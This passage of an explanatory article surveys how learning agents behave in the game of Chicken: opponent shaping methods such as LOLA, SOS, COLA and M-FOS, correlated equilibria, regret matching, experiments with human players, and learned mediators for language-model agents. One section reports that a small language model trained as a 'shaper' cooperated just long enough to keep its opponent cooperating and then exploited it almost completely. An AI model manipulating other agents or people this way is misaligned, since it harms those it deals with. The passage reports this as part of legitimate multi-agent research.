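- the anticipating term: η · ∂W/∂y · ∂²V/∂x∂y = −3η(2 − 3x)
- the shaping term: η · ∂V/∂y · ∂²W/∂x∂y = −3η(5 − 3x).

A positive total moves Row toward Swerve and a negative total moves it toward Straight.

The anticipating term accounts for how Column's strategy is changing. If Row swerves less than two-thirds of the time, Column is learning to swerve more, which makes Straight more attractive to Row. If Row swerves more often than that, Column is learning to go Straight, so the term pushes Row toward Swerve.

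The shaping term accounts for how Row influences Column's step. Row gains when Column swerves more often, and Column has more reason to swerve when Row goes Straight more often. Row can therefore teach Column to swerve by going Straight, so the shaping term is negative whatever x is. It is negative for any Chicken payoffs, because a player benefits when the other swerves (R > S and T > P), and the other's gain from swerving shrinks as the player swerves more.

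Swapping the −2 and the −4 turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the shaping term has the opposite sign. If Row defects, Column gets 2 less by cooperating than by defecting, but if Row cooperates, the difference is only 1. Shaping therefore pushes Row toward cooperation, because it reduces how much Column loses by cooperating.

The table shows the three terms in Chicken for η = 0.2:

| Current behaviour | Naive | Anticipating | Shaping | Total |
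|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go Straight | 2.0 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Both swerve half the time | 0.5 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Both swerve two-thirds of the time | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Both always swerve | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

Against a naive Column, this push toward Straight helps Row. Suppose Row starts out swerving 80% of the time and Column 50%, and both learn at the same speed. A naive Row would end up yielding because it starts out more likely to swerve. If Row instead uses LOLA with η = 0.2, it wins because it goes Straight more and more often and Column learns to swerve.

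### A language model that learns to shape

LOLA requires the other player's payoffs and current policy. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested ShapeLLM, a method that requires neither. They trained copies of a small open language model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play repeated games by answering with a single token. In Chicken the payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = −5.

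Each episode lasted 20 rounds, and each trial consisted of five consecutive episodes. The naive learner observed the result of the last round and updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper also observed a running count of the outcomes in the trial, and it updated only after each trial. Its objective was its total payoff over the trial, so it could learn strategies with early losses if they led to better behaviour from the other player in later episodes. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

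| First player / second player | First player's payoff per round | Second player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive / naive (10 seeds) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shaper / naive (5 seeds) | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Naive with running counts / naive (5 seeds) | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| Same, with different action labels for the second player (5 seeds) | 1.00 | 3.00 |

In every run one player won and the other yielded, so the averages of 2.00 do not reflect mutual swerving. The random seed determined which player won, just as the starting point determines which of the two basins of attraction simpler naive learners end up in. Against the naive learner, the shaper won consistently. Early in training it began swerving much less often, and the naive learner adapted.

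The last two rows of the table come from a control experiment. To test whether the shaper won only because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. That learner won 80% of the runs, but even before training, the models tended toward the outcome in which it went Straight and the other swerved. When the second player used N and M for its actions instead of S and G, the initial tendency was reversed, and the better-informed player lost every time. The shaper still beat the opponent that used N and M. It averaged between 2.95 and 3.00 against opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

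The experiment used one small model, and the players did not talk to each other. It is also weak evidence of how sophisticated the shaper was. The shaper may simply have learned to always go Straight, which would give it a payoff of 3 against a learner that has come to yield. In the same paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then exploited it almost completely.

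### When both players shape

If both players use LOLA with η = 0.2, they both learn to go Straight in all four situations in the first table, because the total is negative in each. Two LOLA learners that start at 50% and 49% swerving end up crashing in every round, whereas two naive learners that start there end up in fixed roles. LOLA learners still form fixed roles if they start far enough apart, for example at 80% and 20%.

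When both always go Straight, the total is 2 − 21η, so crashing is stable if η is above 2/21, or about 0.095. Below that, the naive term is larger and the players learn to stop crashing.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, measured the cost of such a clash in a Chicken game with a disastrous crash: T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −100. Pairs of learners started from random policies and updated them 100 times. The table gives the average payoff of the learner named on the left:

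| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 0.00 | −0.97 | −1.03 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.87 |
| **M-FOS** | 0.97 | −0.94 | −0.01 |

In this game the two payoffs add up to 0 unless the players crash, so the average score of −85.96 means that two LOLA learners crashed about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues found that, against most random opponents, a LOLA learner went Straight with high probability after a single update. The crashes between two LOLA learners suggest that each keeps going Straight whether or not the other swerves.

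The scores also show why someone might deploy LOLA anyway. A designer choosing between a naive learner and LOLA faces payoffs of 0.94, 0, −0.97 and −85.96, which are again in the order T > R > S > P. In the mixed equilibrium, each designer picks LOLA only about 1% of the time because the crash payoff is so low. They would pick it more often if the crash were milder.

Lu and colleagues propose M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which treats each of the other player's updates as one move in a larger game. After every update, M-FOS chooses a complete new policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose policies that earn high rewards over all 100 updates. It doesn't need a formula for how the other player learns. To prepare two M-FOS learners for each other, Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS learners.

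The resulting score of −0.01 means that two M-FOS learners almost never crashed. They could have swerved together or taken fixed roles that favoured each player equally often, since both patterns would average about 0. The two naive learners' score of 0.00 is ambiguous in the same way.

When both learners began with random policies, M-FOS yielded to LOLA, because LOLA was going Straight after one update and resisting would have greatly reduced M-FOS's reward. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, that single early move reversed the roles, and M-FOS averaged 0.5 while LOLA averaged −1.5.

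### Agents that can predict each other

The LOLA learners in the equations above can change only how often they swerve. An agent that can react to the other player can also offer to swerve if the other does, which gives the other a reason to swerve besides avoiding a crash.

Hutter gave agents this ability by letting each predict how the other would play against it. Each agent learned how often to base its move on a prediction, how likely it was to swerve after predicting Swerve or Straight, and what to do when it made no prediction. Each had to ignore the other with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, so that they wouldn't predict each other's predictions forever. The payoffs were T = 40, R = 30, S = 0 and P = −30. The agents updated after every round, and Hutter ran 100 pairs for 1,000 updates at each setting.

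With a very low look-ahead rate, LOLA learners behaved like naive learners and formed fixed roles. At intermediate rates, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome. In an ordinary repeated game with a discount factor of 0.99, where agents reacted to the last round instead of a prediction, mutual swerving was more common over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

The results depended heavily on how the agents calculated their gradients. Hutter's main experiments used the exact gradient, which is based on the payoff at the point the other player's step would reach. The original version of LOLA uses a first-order approximation, which extends the current slopes in a straight line however far the learner looks ahead. With this version and a high look-ahead rate, both agents ended up playing Straight.

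Even without crashes, the agents' designers had a problem. Suppose two designers each choose a look-ahead rate for a LOLA agent that uses the exact gradient. Hutter calculated what the first designer's agent would earn in a final round after training:

| First designer's rate | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 3 | Other chooses 10 | Other chooses 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
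| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Whatever rate the other designer chooses, a rate of 3 is the best choice or within the margin of error of it. When both choose 3, each earns about 21, which is close to the average of 20 from fixed roles and well below the 30 from mutual swerving. If the designers consider only the rates 1 and 3, their choice looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the difference between 22.5 and 21.2 is too small to be certain.

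Looking further ahead was not always an advantage. Agents with a rate of 10 yielded to agents with a rate of 1 every time. According to Hutter, using a high rate means assuming that the other agent will keep moving in its current direction for a long way, and this assumption becomes less accurate with distance.

In Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma, a rate of 3 was also close to the best choice against every opponent, and two agents that used it earned almost the full reward for mutual cooperation. Both designers wanted the same outcome, or at least could not do better by steering toward another. In Chicken, each designer still tried to reach the equilibrium they preferred.

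### Attempts to repair LOLA

Letcher and co-authors showed a weakness of LOLA in their tandem game. Each player chooses a number, x or y, and the payoffs are −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each player gains from raising its own number, but both lose as the total moves away from zero. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with payoffs that add up to 0. Two LOLA learners each raise their own number because they predict that the other will lower its number in response, behaviour that Letcher and co-authors called "arrogant". With η = 0.1 they settle at x + y ≈ 1.31, and their payoffs add up to about −0.82.

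Their remedy, SOS (stable opponent shaping), multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1 that is recalculated at every step. This number is small enough that the shaping term cannot reverse the direction given by the naive and anticipating terms together, and the number goes to zero where the naive gradient does. In the tandem game, two SOS learners settle at x + y = 1. But Hutter found that LOLA exploits SOS there, so a designer does better with LOLA whichever method the other designer chooses.

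In Chicken, SOS prevents only some crashes. When both players always go Straight, the naive and anticipating terms sum to 2 − 6η. If η is below 1/3, this sum is positive, so SOS reduces the shaping term until the players move toward Swerve. At η = 0.2, for example, two SOS learners would stop crashing, but two LOLA learners would not. Above 1/3, the anticipating term alone keeps both going Straight, because each wrongly expects the other to swerve more than two-thirds of the time after its next step, and SOS has no safeguard against that mistake. This agrees with Hutter's experiments, in which first-order SOS learners with high look-ahead rates also crashed. With the exact gradient, SOS learners formed fixed roles at every rate and never swerved together more often than naive learners.

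*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) examines a different flaw in LOLA, which is that a learner assumes its opponent is naive even when the opponent also uses LOLA. The learner could instead assume that the opponent uses LOLA, then that the opponent accounts for this assumption, and so on. In Chicken with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −100, Willi and colleagues found that this process works only for very low look-ahead rates. Above a threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, each additional level makes the two players' assumptions about each other less consistent.

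COLA (consistent LOLA) avoids the infinite series. It trains two neural networks, one for each player, so that each outputs the right learning step given the step the other outputs. At a high look-ahead rate, pairs of COLA learners swerved in Chicken, while first-order LOLA and SOS learners crashed.

LOLA learners with the exact gradient make the same false assumption about the opponent, but they also swerved in the same experiment, so the assumption alone doesn't explain the crashes. The approximation seems to matter more there, but it can't be the whole explanation either. In the equations for players without memory, the first-order gradient is exact because each player's payoff changes at a constant rate as the other's probability changes. Crashing is still stable for η above 0.095. Lu and colleagues also write LOLA in its exact form and report crashes with the same payoffs. How the learners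 represent their policies, how large their steps are and where they start probably all affect whether they crash.

Willi and colleagues also prove that consistency does not always prevent arrogance. In the tandem game, some consistent learning steps move both players away from every point where naive learners would settle.

### Reasoning about how the opponent reasons

A player can also anticipate an opponent without calculating gradients. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) uses a hierarchy of learners. A level-0 learner ignores the opponent. A level-1 learner predicts the opponent's move from past frequencies, as in fictitious play. A level-2 learner assumes that its opponent is at level 1 and keeps an estimate of the opponent's payoffs, which it uses to predict the opponent's next move.

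The experiments use the payoffs T = 1, R = 0, S = −2 and P = −4, so the results can be compared directly with the calculations above. One opponent was WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast"), an older learning rule that adjusts its behaviour faster when it is doing badly. The other was LOQA, a recent shaping method that models its opponent as a softmax Q-learner and chooses its behaviour based on how such a learner would respond.

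| Learner | Against WoLF-PHC | Against LOQA |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yields | Yields |
| Level 2 | Wins | Both crash |
| Infers the opponent's type | – | Yields, for −2 per round |

Going from level 1 to level 2 reversed the result against WoLF-PHC, because the level-2 learner correctly predicted that its opponent would adapt. Against LOQA, the same prediction was wrong. Each learner played as if the other would concede, and they kept crashing. Gallego and colleagues found the same pattern with POLA, a successor to LOLA.

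The learner in the last row keeps several models of the opponent and counts how often each has correctly predicted the opponent's move. Against LOQA, it learned that the opponent would keep going Straight, so it swerved, which was the best available reply.

### Why the crash lasts

Permanent crashing lasts here even though it is not a Nash equilibrium. Either player would get −2 instead of −4 by swerving, but each compares only the payoffs it expects after the other has responded.

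When two LOLA learners with η = 0.2 always go Straight, Row predicts that Column will swerve 40% of the time after Column's next step, which would give Row a payoff of −2. Row also predicts that if it began to swerve 10% of the time, Column would swerve only 34% of the time and Row's payoff would be about −2.2. Row therefore keeps going Straight. Column makes the same calculation about Row, so it keeps going Straight too, and both get −4. Row would get −3.8 if it swerved 10% of the time while Column kept going Straight.

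After a crash, the next step starts from the same position and leads to the same prediction, so the crash is a rest point. Both players are wrong about each other, and the crash is stable because a small change in either player's behaviour does not correct the error.

LOQA has a similar flaw in the version that Gallego and colleagues tested. It estimates the payoffs from experience but calculates the opponent's behaviour from those payoffs and its own policy. For example, suppose LOQA assumes that the opponent uses a softmax temperature of 0.5. If LOQA always goes Straight, it calculates that the opponent will swerve 98% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 0.91. The actual payoff against the level-2 learner is −4. Further crashes confirm the crash payoff of −4 but don't change the prediction that the opponent will swerve.

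With this temperature, unless LOQA already swerves more than about 96% of the time, its estimated payoff rises as it goes Straight more often, whatever the opponent actually does. Two LOQA learners that both start below that rate would therefore end up always going Straight. The level-2 learner makes a similar mistake. It predicts that an opponent who keeps facing Straight will swerve, and it keeps modeling the opponent as level 1 even when the opponent doesn't swerve.

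The type-inferring learner escapes the repeated crashes because it checks its predictions against the opponent's moves, a small addition that any shaper could include. But conceding helps the stubborn opponent more than the learner. It raises the learner's payoff from −4 to −2, the worst that any equilibrium allows, and the opponent's from −4 to 1, although the opponent has learned nothing. The ability to recognise a stubborn opponent therefore protects a player from endless crashes but encourages the stubbornness that causes them.

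The players make these mistakes because they are wrong about each other's behaviour, so better knowledge of the payoffs would not prevent them. How players value the payoffs they know also matters. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulate games between AI agents that maximise expected payoff and human-like agents that follow prospect theory. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Some of the human-like agents know all the payoffs from the start, and others have to learn them.

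The standard formula that Waldner and colleagues give makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and it compresses large gains and losses. Leaving aside the theory's distortion of probabilities, its effect in Chicken depends on the reference point. If both players treat 0 as normal, they swerve 78% of the time in the mixed equilibrium instead of 67%, and crashes fall from 11% of rounds to 5%. If both have come to regard winning as normal, even mutual swerving feels like a loss, so they swerve only 60% of the time and crash in 16% of rounds. Two players who each expect to win can therefore crash more often than players without loss aversion, even if both know the exact payoff from a crash.

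### Switching the shaping off

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, treat shaping as a way to move a pair of learners from one basin of attraction into another. Once the pair is in the intended basin, the shaper can stop shaping, because ordinary learning can take the pair to the equilibrium there.

There is also a mathematical reason to stop shaping. At an equilibrium in which both players randomise, the naive gradient is zero but the shaping term usually isn't; at the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, it is −9η. A learner that keeps shaping therefore settles at a point that isn't an equilibrium of the original game, or moves away altogether. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that if shaping fades out after the learners have come close enough to a stable equilibrium, they converge to it.

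In the stag hunt, naive learners reached joint stag hunting from 27% of a grid of starting points, and learners that took each other's learning into account reached it from 43%. Every starting point that led naive learners to cooperate still led to cooperation. In a separate test, runs succeeded about as often when the shaping was faded out (42.5%) as when it stayed on (41.25%). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of runs that ended in cooperation rose from 8% to 37%. The method was much less reliable with neural networks. In a cooking game that requires coordination, none of 25 runs succeeded when the shaping stopped at a fixed time, apparently because the learners had not yet reached a good basin.

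In Chicken, a single shaper could use the same schedule to its advantage. Once it has taught a naive opponent to yield, it can become an ordinary learner and keep the better role, because fixed roles are stable without shaping.

Fading can also free two shapers that are stuck in a crash. As η falls below 0.095, the naive term becomes stronger than the other two, and both players start to swerve. Once the shaping is gone, they settle into fixed roles like any other pair of naive learners, with chance again determining which one yields. The crashes can therefore end even if neither learner discovers that its model of the other was wrong.

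Steering works in the stag hunt because both hunters prefer the same equilibrium, so whatever one does to move the pair toward it also helps the other. That success does not carry over to Chicken, where the players are trying to enter different basins of attraction, and the harder each pushes, the more likely they are to reach neither.

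## Shared signals and learners that minimise regret

Players who each want the other to yield can use a signal from outside the game to settle who does. Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment are playing Chicken, and a traffic light shows which one should stop. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses two such cars to explain correlated equilibrium, a rule for sending each player a recommendation that each does best to follow if the other does. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974, though according to Forges and Ray, Rosenthal was the first to use the name, in the same year.

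A traffic light that is equally likely to favour either driver works like a coin toss that both can see. Each signal corresponds to one of the two pure equilibria, so neither driver gains by disobeying, even without a fine. Each driver averages −1/2, compared with −2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

Each driver needs some trust that the other will obey the signal. The driver at green must be more than two-thirds sure, which is the usual threshold for going Straight, while the driver at red needs to be only one-third sure.

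### Private recommendations

A mediator can do better than a traffic light by telling each player only its own instruction. Suppose the mediator tells both players to swerve with probability 1/2, Row to go straight and Column to swerve with probability 1/4, and Row to swerve and Column to go straight with probability 1/4. Both players know these probabilities.

If Row hears "Straight", it knows that Column has heard "Swerve", so obeying pays 1 and disobeying pays 0. If Row hears "Swerve", which happens three-quarters of the time, the chance that Column has also heard "Swerve" is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Row's expected payoffs are then

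- for Swerve: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−2) = −2/3
- for Straight: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−4) = −2/3.

Neither Row nor Column gains by disobeying. Each player's average payoff is 3/4 × (−2/3) + 1/4 × 1 = −1/4, half the loss they average with the traffic light. The instructions must be private, because if Row could also hear Column's, it would go Straight every time Column was about to swerve.

To see that no other correlated equilibrium gives the pair a higher total, let a be the probability that both swerve, b that only Row swerves, c that only Column swerves, and d that they crash. The players obey when

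- 2b ≥ a and 2c ≥ a, so that neither disobeys an instruction to swerve
- c ≥ 2d and b ≥ 2d, so that neither disobeys an instruction to go Straight.

The total payoff is −(b + c) − 8d, so crashes should never happen. Adding the two conditions in the first line gives b + c ≥ a, so at least half the time exactly one player must swerve. The best total is therefore −1/2, and only the mediator just described achieves it.

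A player who hears "Swerve" from this mediator is indifferent, and so has little reason to obey. Lowering a to 0.48 and raising b and c to 0.26 makes obeying better by about 0.05 and lowers each player's average payoff by only 0.01. A worse crash lets the mediator recommend mutual swerving more often. With P = −10, it can tell both players to swerve 80% of the time, and each averages −0.1. If T is 3 instead of 1, taking turns gives a higher total than mutual swerving, so the traffic light is the best signal.

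Some correlated equilibria are worse than having no signal. If in a fifth of rounds a mediator tells both players to go Straight, and in the rest it tells exactly one of them to swerve, obeying is still a best reply, but each player averages −1.2.

Mutual swerving in every round is not a correlated equilibrium, because b and c would be 0 and the first line would fail. *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026) describes a way around this limit. Two firms choose whether to expand in a market with room for only one expansion. They know that an analyst never advises both to expand, but not how often the analyst recommends each of the other three combinations, so they treat the three as equally likely. Each is then willing to follow advice to stay small. The analyst can therefore give both firms this advice every time, and each gets 5 instead of the 14/3 from the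 best correlated equilibrium. This would be hard to repeat with the same two firms, since each would notice that the other never expands.

### Regret matching

Players may be able to reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, because they share a history of play. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a learning rule called regret matching. A player's regret for swerving is how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had gone Straight every time it swerved, with the other player's moves unchanged. If the change would not have helped, the regret is zero. Regret for going Straight is defined the same way, with the two moves swapped.

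After each round, the player looks up the regret for the action it has just taken. It switches to the other action with a probability equal to this regret divided by a fixed number μ, and otherwise repeats its action. μ must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating.

For example, suppose Row looks back on ten rounds:

| Row's action | Rounds in which Column swerved | Rounds in which Column went Straight | Total gain from the other action | Regret per round |
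|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 5 (gain of 1 each) | 1 (loss of 2) | 3 | 0.3 |
| **Straight** | 1 (loss of 1) | 3 (gain of 2 each) | 5 | 0.5 |

With μ = 10, Row switches with probability 3% if it has just swerved and 5% if it has just gone Straight. Row can regret both actions at once because, whichever action it took, Column usually took the same one.

The chance of repeating an action keeps players from always switching together. Hart and Mas-Colell give the example of a coordination game in which two players start with a mismatch. If both switched whenever they had any regret, they would go from one mismatch to the other for ever. In Chicken, two players with identical histories also have identical regrets, but each decides at random whether to switch, so sooner or later only one of them does. Players using fictitious play do not randomise in this way, so they can remain in lockstep.

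A player using regret matching must know its own payoffs and see the other player's moves, but it does not need to know the other player's payoffs. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell later adapted the rule to players who see only the payoffs they receive.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Hart and Mas-Colell's main theorem is that if every player uses regret matching, the joint frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. These frequencies are the shares of past rounds in which both swerved, only Row swerved, only Column swerved, and both crashed. The theorem doesn't predict what the players will do in any particular round.

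Chicken shows why minimising regret leads to this set. Let a, b, c and d now stand for shares of past rounds. If Row had gone Straight whenever it swerved, it would have gained 1 in a share a of the rounds and lost 2 in a share b. The average gain is a − 2b, which is zero or less exactly when 2b ≥ a, the condition for Row to obey an instruction to swerve. The other three conditions correspond to regrets in the same way, so when all regrets vanish, the frequencies satisfy every condition for a correlated equilibrium.

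Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, had earlier proved a similar result for players who forecast each other's moves. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. If both players make calibrated forecasts and play a best reply, with a fixed rule for ties, the joint frequencies of their moves also approach the set of correlated equilibria. Players who use fictitious play and move in lockstep are not calibrated, because whenever one forecasts a more than two-thirds chance that the other will swerve, the other goes Straight. Foster and Vohra also proved that a player can stay calibrated against any opponent by randomising its forecasts.

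Garrido-Merchán warns that no-regret learners are often said to reach correlated equilibria when they reach only coarse correlated equilibria, a larger set. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by taking one action in every round. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player would gain by replacing one action with another whenever they would have played it. With two actions, the conditions are equivalent, because always going Straight changes only the rounds in which the player would have swerved. In Chicken, any two learners whose average regret vanishes therefore approach the set of correlated equilibria.

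This limits how much they can cooperate. The conditions on a, b, c and d imply that, in the long run, such learners both swerve in at most half of all rounds and crash in at most a fifth. Their payoffs average −1/4 each at best, whereas two players who always swerve get 0 each.

Two players using win-stay, lose-shift can both keep swerving even though each has a regret of 1 per round. This regret is misleading because it is calculated as if the other player would have kept swerving after a defection. Learners that drive this regret to zero give up the cooperation that retaliation could have protected.

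### Why no-regret learning does not decide who yields

The theorems do not determine which correlated equilibrium the learners will approach, or whether they will approach a single one. The set of correlated equilibria includes both assignments of fixed roles, turn-taking and the mixed equilibrium. Regret can vanish even under fixed roles, the most unequal outcome, because the player who always yields would have crashed by going Straight instead.

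Regret matching is biased toward such outcomes in one respect. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that once the frequencies enter the set for good, all regrets are zero and both players keep repeating their last moves. The frequencies then converge to a pure equilibrium, which in Chicken means fixed roles. Otherwise, they keep leaving the set, though by smaller and smaller margins. So two regret matchers cannot settle on the ideal mediator's probabilities, or even on regular turn-taking.

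Foster and Vohra proved that in almost every game, players can reach any correlated equilibrium with some pair of calibrated forecasting rules. Chicken meets the condition in their proof because each action is the only best reply to a range of forecasts. The proof starts with a sequence of moves that has the desired frequencies and gives each player forecasts to match. For turn-taking, Row could forecast that Column will swerve in odd rounds and go Straight in even ones, while Column forecasts the reverse pattern for Row. Both players' forecasts are then correct, and their moves are best replies.

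But the two rules match only because they are chosen together in the proof. If each player expected the other to yield in odd rounds, they would crash in those rounds. Calibration would then force them to revise their forecasts, but it does not determine who should revise first, so the disagreement about roles would remain as a disagreement about forecasts.

### Whether people follow recommendations

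A recommendation solves this problem only if people follow it. *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007) in which participants followed recommendations in Chicken when they played against automated opponents that always followed theirs. People playing against each other have no such guarantee, and doubts about whether the other player will comply can make disobeying the better choice.

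Duffy and Feltovich tested several kinds of recommendation in *Correlated equilibria, good and bad* (2010). Their payoffs were T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0, for which the mixed equilibrium pays 5.4. Participants met random partners and received private recommendations for 20 rounds. They knew the probabilities, which differed between treatments:

| Recommendations | Both swerve | Exactly one swerves | Crash | Average payoff if both obey | Correlated equilibrium? |
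|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | Yes |
| **Good** | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.33 | Yes |
| **Bad** | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.8 | Yes |
| **Very good** | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.8 | No |

The "very good" recommendations would have benefited everyone if everyone had followed them. But a player who heard "Swerve" could be 89% sure that the other had heard it too, so going Straight had an expected payoff of 8, compared with about 6.6 for swerving.

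Duffy and Feltovich found that participants typically followed recommendations only if they came from a correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. Their rejection of recommendations from correlated equilibria with lower payoffs counts more against the theory, since following these is a best reply if the other player does too. People seem to consider whether a scheme is worth joining, which is not part of the definition of correlated equilibrium.

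The game also affects how often people follow signals. Bone, Drouvelis and Ray compared Chicken with two versions of Battle of the Sexes in *Coordination in 2 x 2 Games by Following Recommendations from Correlated Equilibria*. The public and private signals they chose offered the same expected payoffs, but how often people followed them varied significantly between treatments. According to Friedman and colleagues' summary, people followed a public signal and coordinated more often in the symmetric Battle of the Sexes than in Chicken.

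These participants knew how the signals worked. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy asked whether agents could learn to use signals without knowing their probabilities, or even that the other player received a signal. Each agent in their model holds 180 strategies. Each strategy has a probability of following the recommendation and two moves to use otherwise, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds. Every two rounds, the agent makes small random changes to its strategies, works out what each would have earned, and keeps copies of the more successful ones.

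Arifovic and colleagues ran the model 500 times for each treatment in Duffy and Feltovich's Chicken experiment and in a Battle of the Sexes experiment by Duffy and other co-authors. They concluded that the model can learn the correlated equilibria of both games much as people do. In Battle of the Sexes with changing partners, the model coordinated in 98% of the last ten rounds, and people did so in 99%.

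A signal was less useful when it had no obvious meaning. In one treatment, participants saw "@" or "#" instead of the name of an action. People with changing partners coordinated in only 67% of the last ten rounds, while people in fixed pairs coordinated in all of them. The model's fixed pairs reached 93%, but mostly by learning to ignore the symbols and settle into a pattern of their own.

### People who see their regret on a screen

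Friedman and colleagues tested the idea behind regret matching directly, with no mediator. In their Chicken sessions, 136 participants played eight games of 50 rounds each, with a fixed partner in each game. The payoffs were T = 600, R = 500, S = 200 and P = 100. Some participants saw bars comparing what their current action had earned with what the other action would have earned in the same rounds. Others saw the average payoff each action had earned so far.

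In the low-information sessions, participants saw little besides these bars and their own history. In the high-information sessions, they also saw the payoff matrix and their partner's moves and payoffs. The results for the last 30 rounds of each game were:

| Display | Both swerved | Exactly one swerved | Crash | Pairs with payoffs in the correlated-equilibrium range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the other action would have earned, low information** | 7% | 85% | 7% | 57% |
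| **Past averages, low information** | 39% | 49% | 12% | 36% |
| **What the other action would have earned, high information** | 58% | 26% | 17% | 17% |
| **Past averages, high information** | 44% | 34% | 23% | 28% |

The range covers 27% of all feasible payoffs, so 27% of pairs would fall inside it if payoffs were spread evenly. The low-information pairs fell inside it significantly more often than that, but the high-information pairs did not.

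The pairs in the first row came closest to meeting the conditions of Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, and most of them played one of the pure equilibria. Friedman and colleagues had hoped to see the fair correlated equilibrium, in which both players swerve a third of the time, exactly one swerves otherwise, and each averages about 433. The second row's figures are closer to this equilibrium but are weak evidence that any pair played it, because they average over very different pairs. Many pairs nearly always swerved together for 500 each, while others were scattered across the range.

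The displays probably encouraged different choices. After a run of mutual swerving, the first kind of bar shows that Straight would have earned 600 instead of 500, which makes defecting more tempting. Past averages include the crashes that earlier defections led to, so they make Straight look less attractive.

With full information, many pairs ignored the invitation. In the third row, participants were less likely to switch when the display showed a larger gain from switching, because so many kept to mutual swerving. Each participant had a fixed partner and could see how that partner responded, so they had good reason to distrust a calculation that assumed the partner would not respond.

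### Mediators that learn what to recommend

The mediators discussed so far all follow fixed probabilities, which a designer has to work out for each game. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* (2026), Liu, Riemer and colleagues instead trained a controller to mediate between language-model agents that often settled on poor equilibria. The controller decided when to intervene, and it learned by reinforcement from the agents' welfare alone, without access to their internal workings.

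The learned mediator did significantly better than never intervening or always intervening, and about as well as mid-ranking hand-designed mediators. It learned to stay passive in games where the agents already coordinated well, but it generalised poorly when the agents' prompts changed. The paper's abstract describes the test games as "classical matrix games" and Bertrand price competition, in which firms compete by setting prices. It does not mention Chicken, so these results are not evidence that the method settles who yields.

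If welfare means the sum of payoffs, fixed roles and turn-taking in Chicken both score −1 per round with the payoffs 1, 0, −2 and −4. Training a controller on that sum would therefore not favour turn-taking, even though it is fairer.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) tests a mediator that learns what to recommend while the players are also learning. In the stag hunt, the players began following its advice after the first few updates, well before the advice was good. The mediator then gradually shifted its recommendations toward joint stag hunting. The paper acknowledges that this is an easy case, because the best outcome is already a strict equilibrium. In Chicken, if a mediator moved toward recommending mutual swerving every time, the players would stop following its advice before it got there.

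### Reasoners that predict each other

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* applies Foster and Vohra's argument to logical inductors. These are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to precise statements, including statements about what another reasoner will do, and improve those probabilities over time. Their predictions become calibrated, so if they play best replies, the joint frequencies of their actions should approach the set of correlated equilibria.

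The post illustrates this with Chicken. One reasoner starts with a bias against swerving on even days, and the other has the same bias on odd days. Each learns which days the other goes Straight, and swerves on those days. If one experiments with going Straight on one of the other's days, it crashes, so the turn-taking can outlast the original biases. The post presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it. The example also builds the solution into the starting biases, much as Foster and Vohra's proof builds it into the forecasts.

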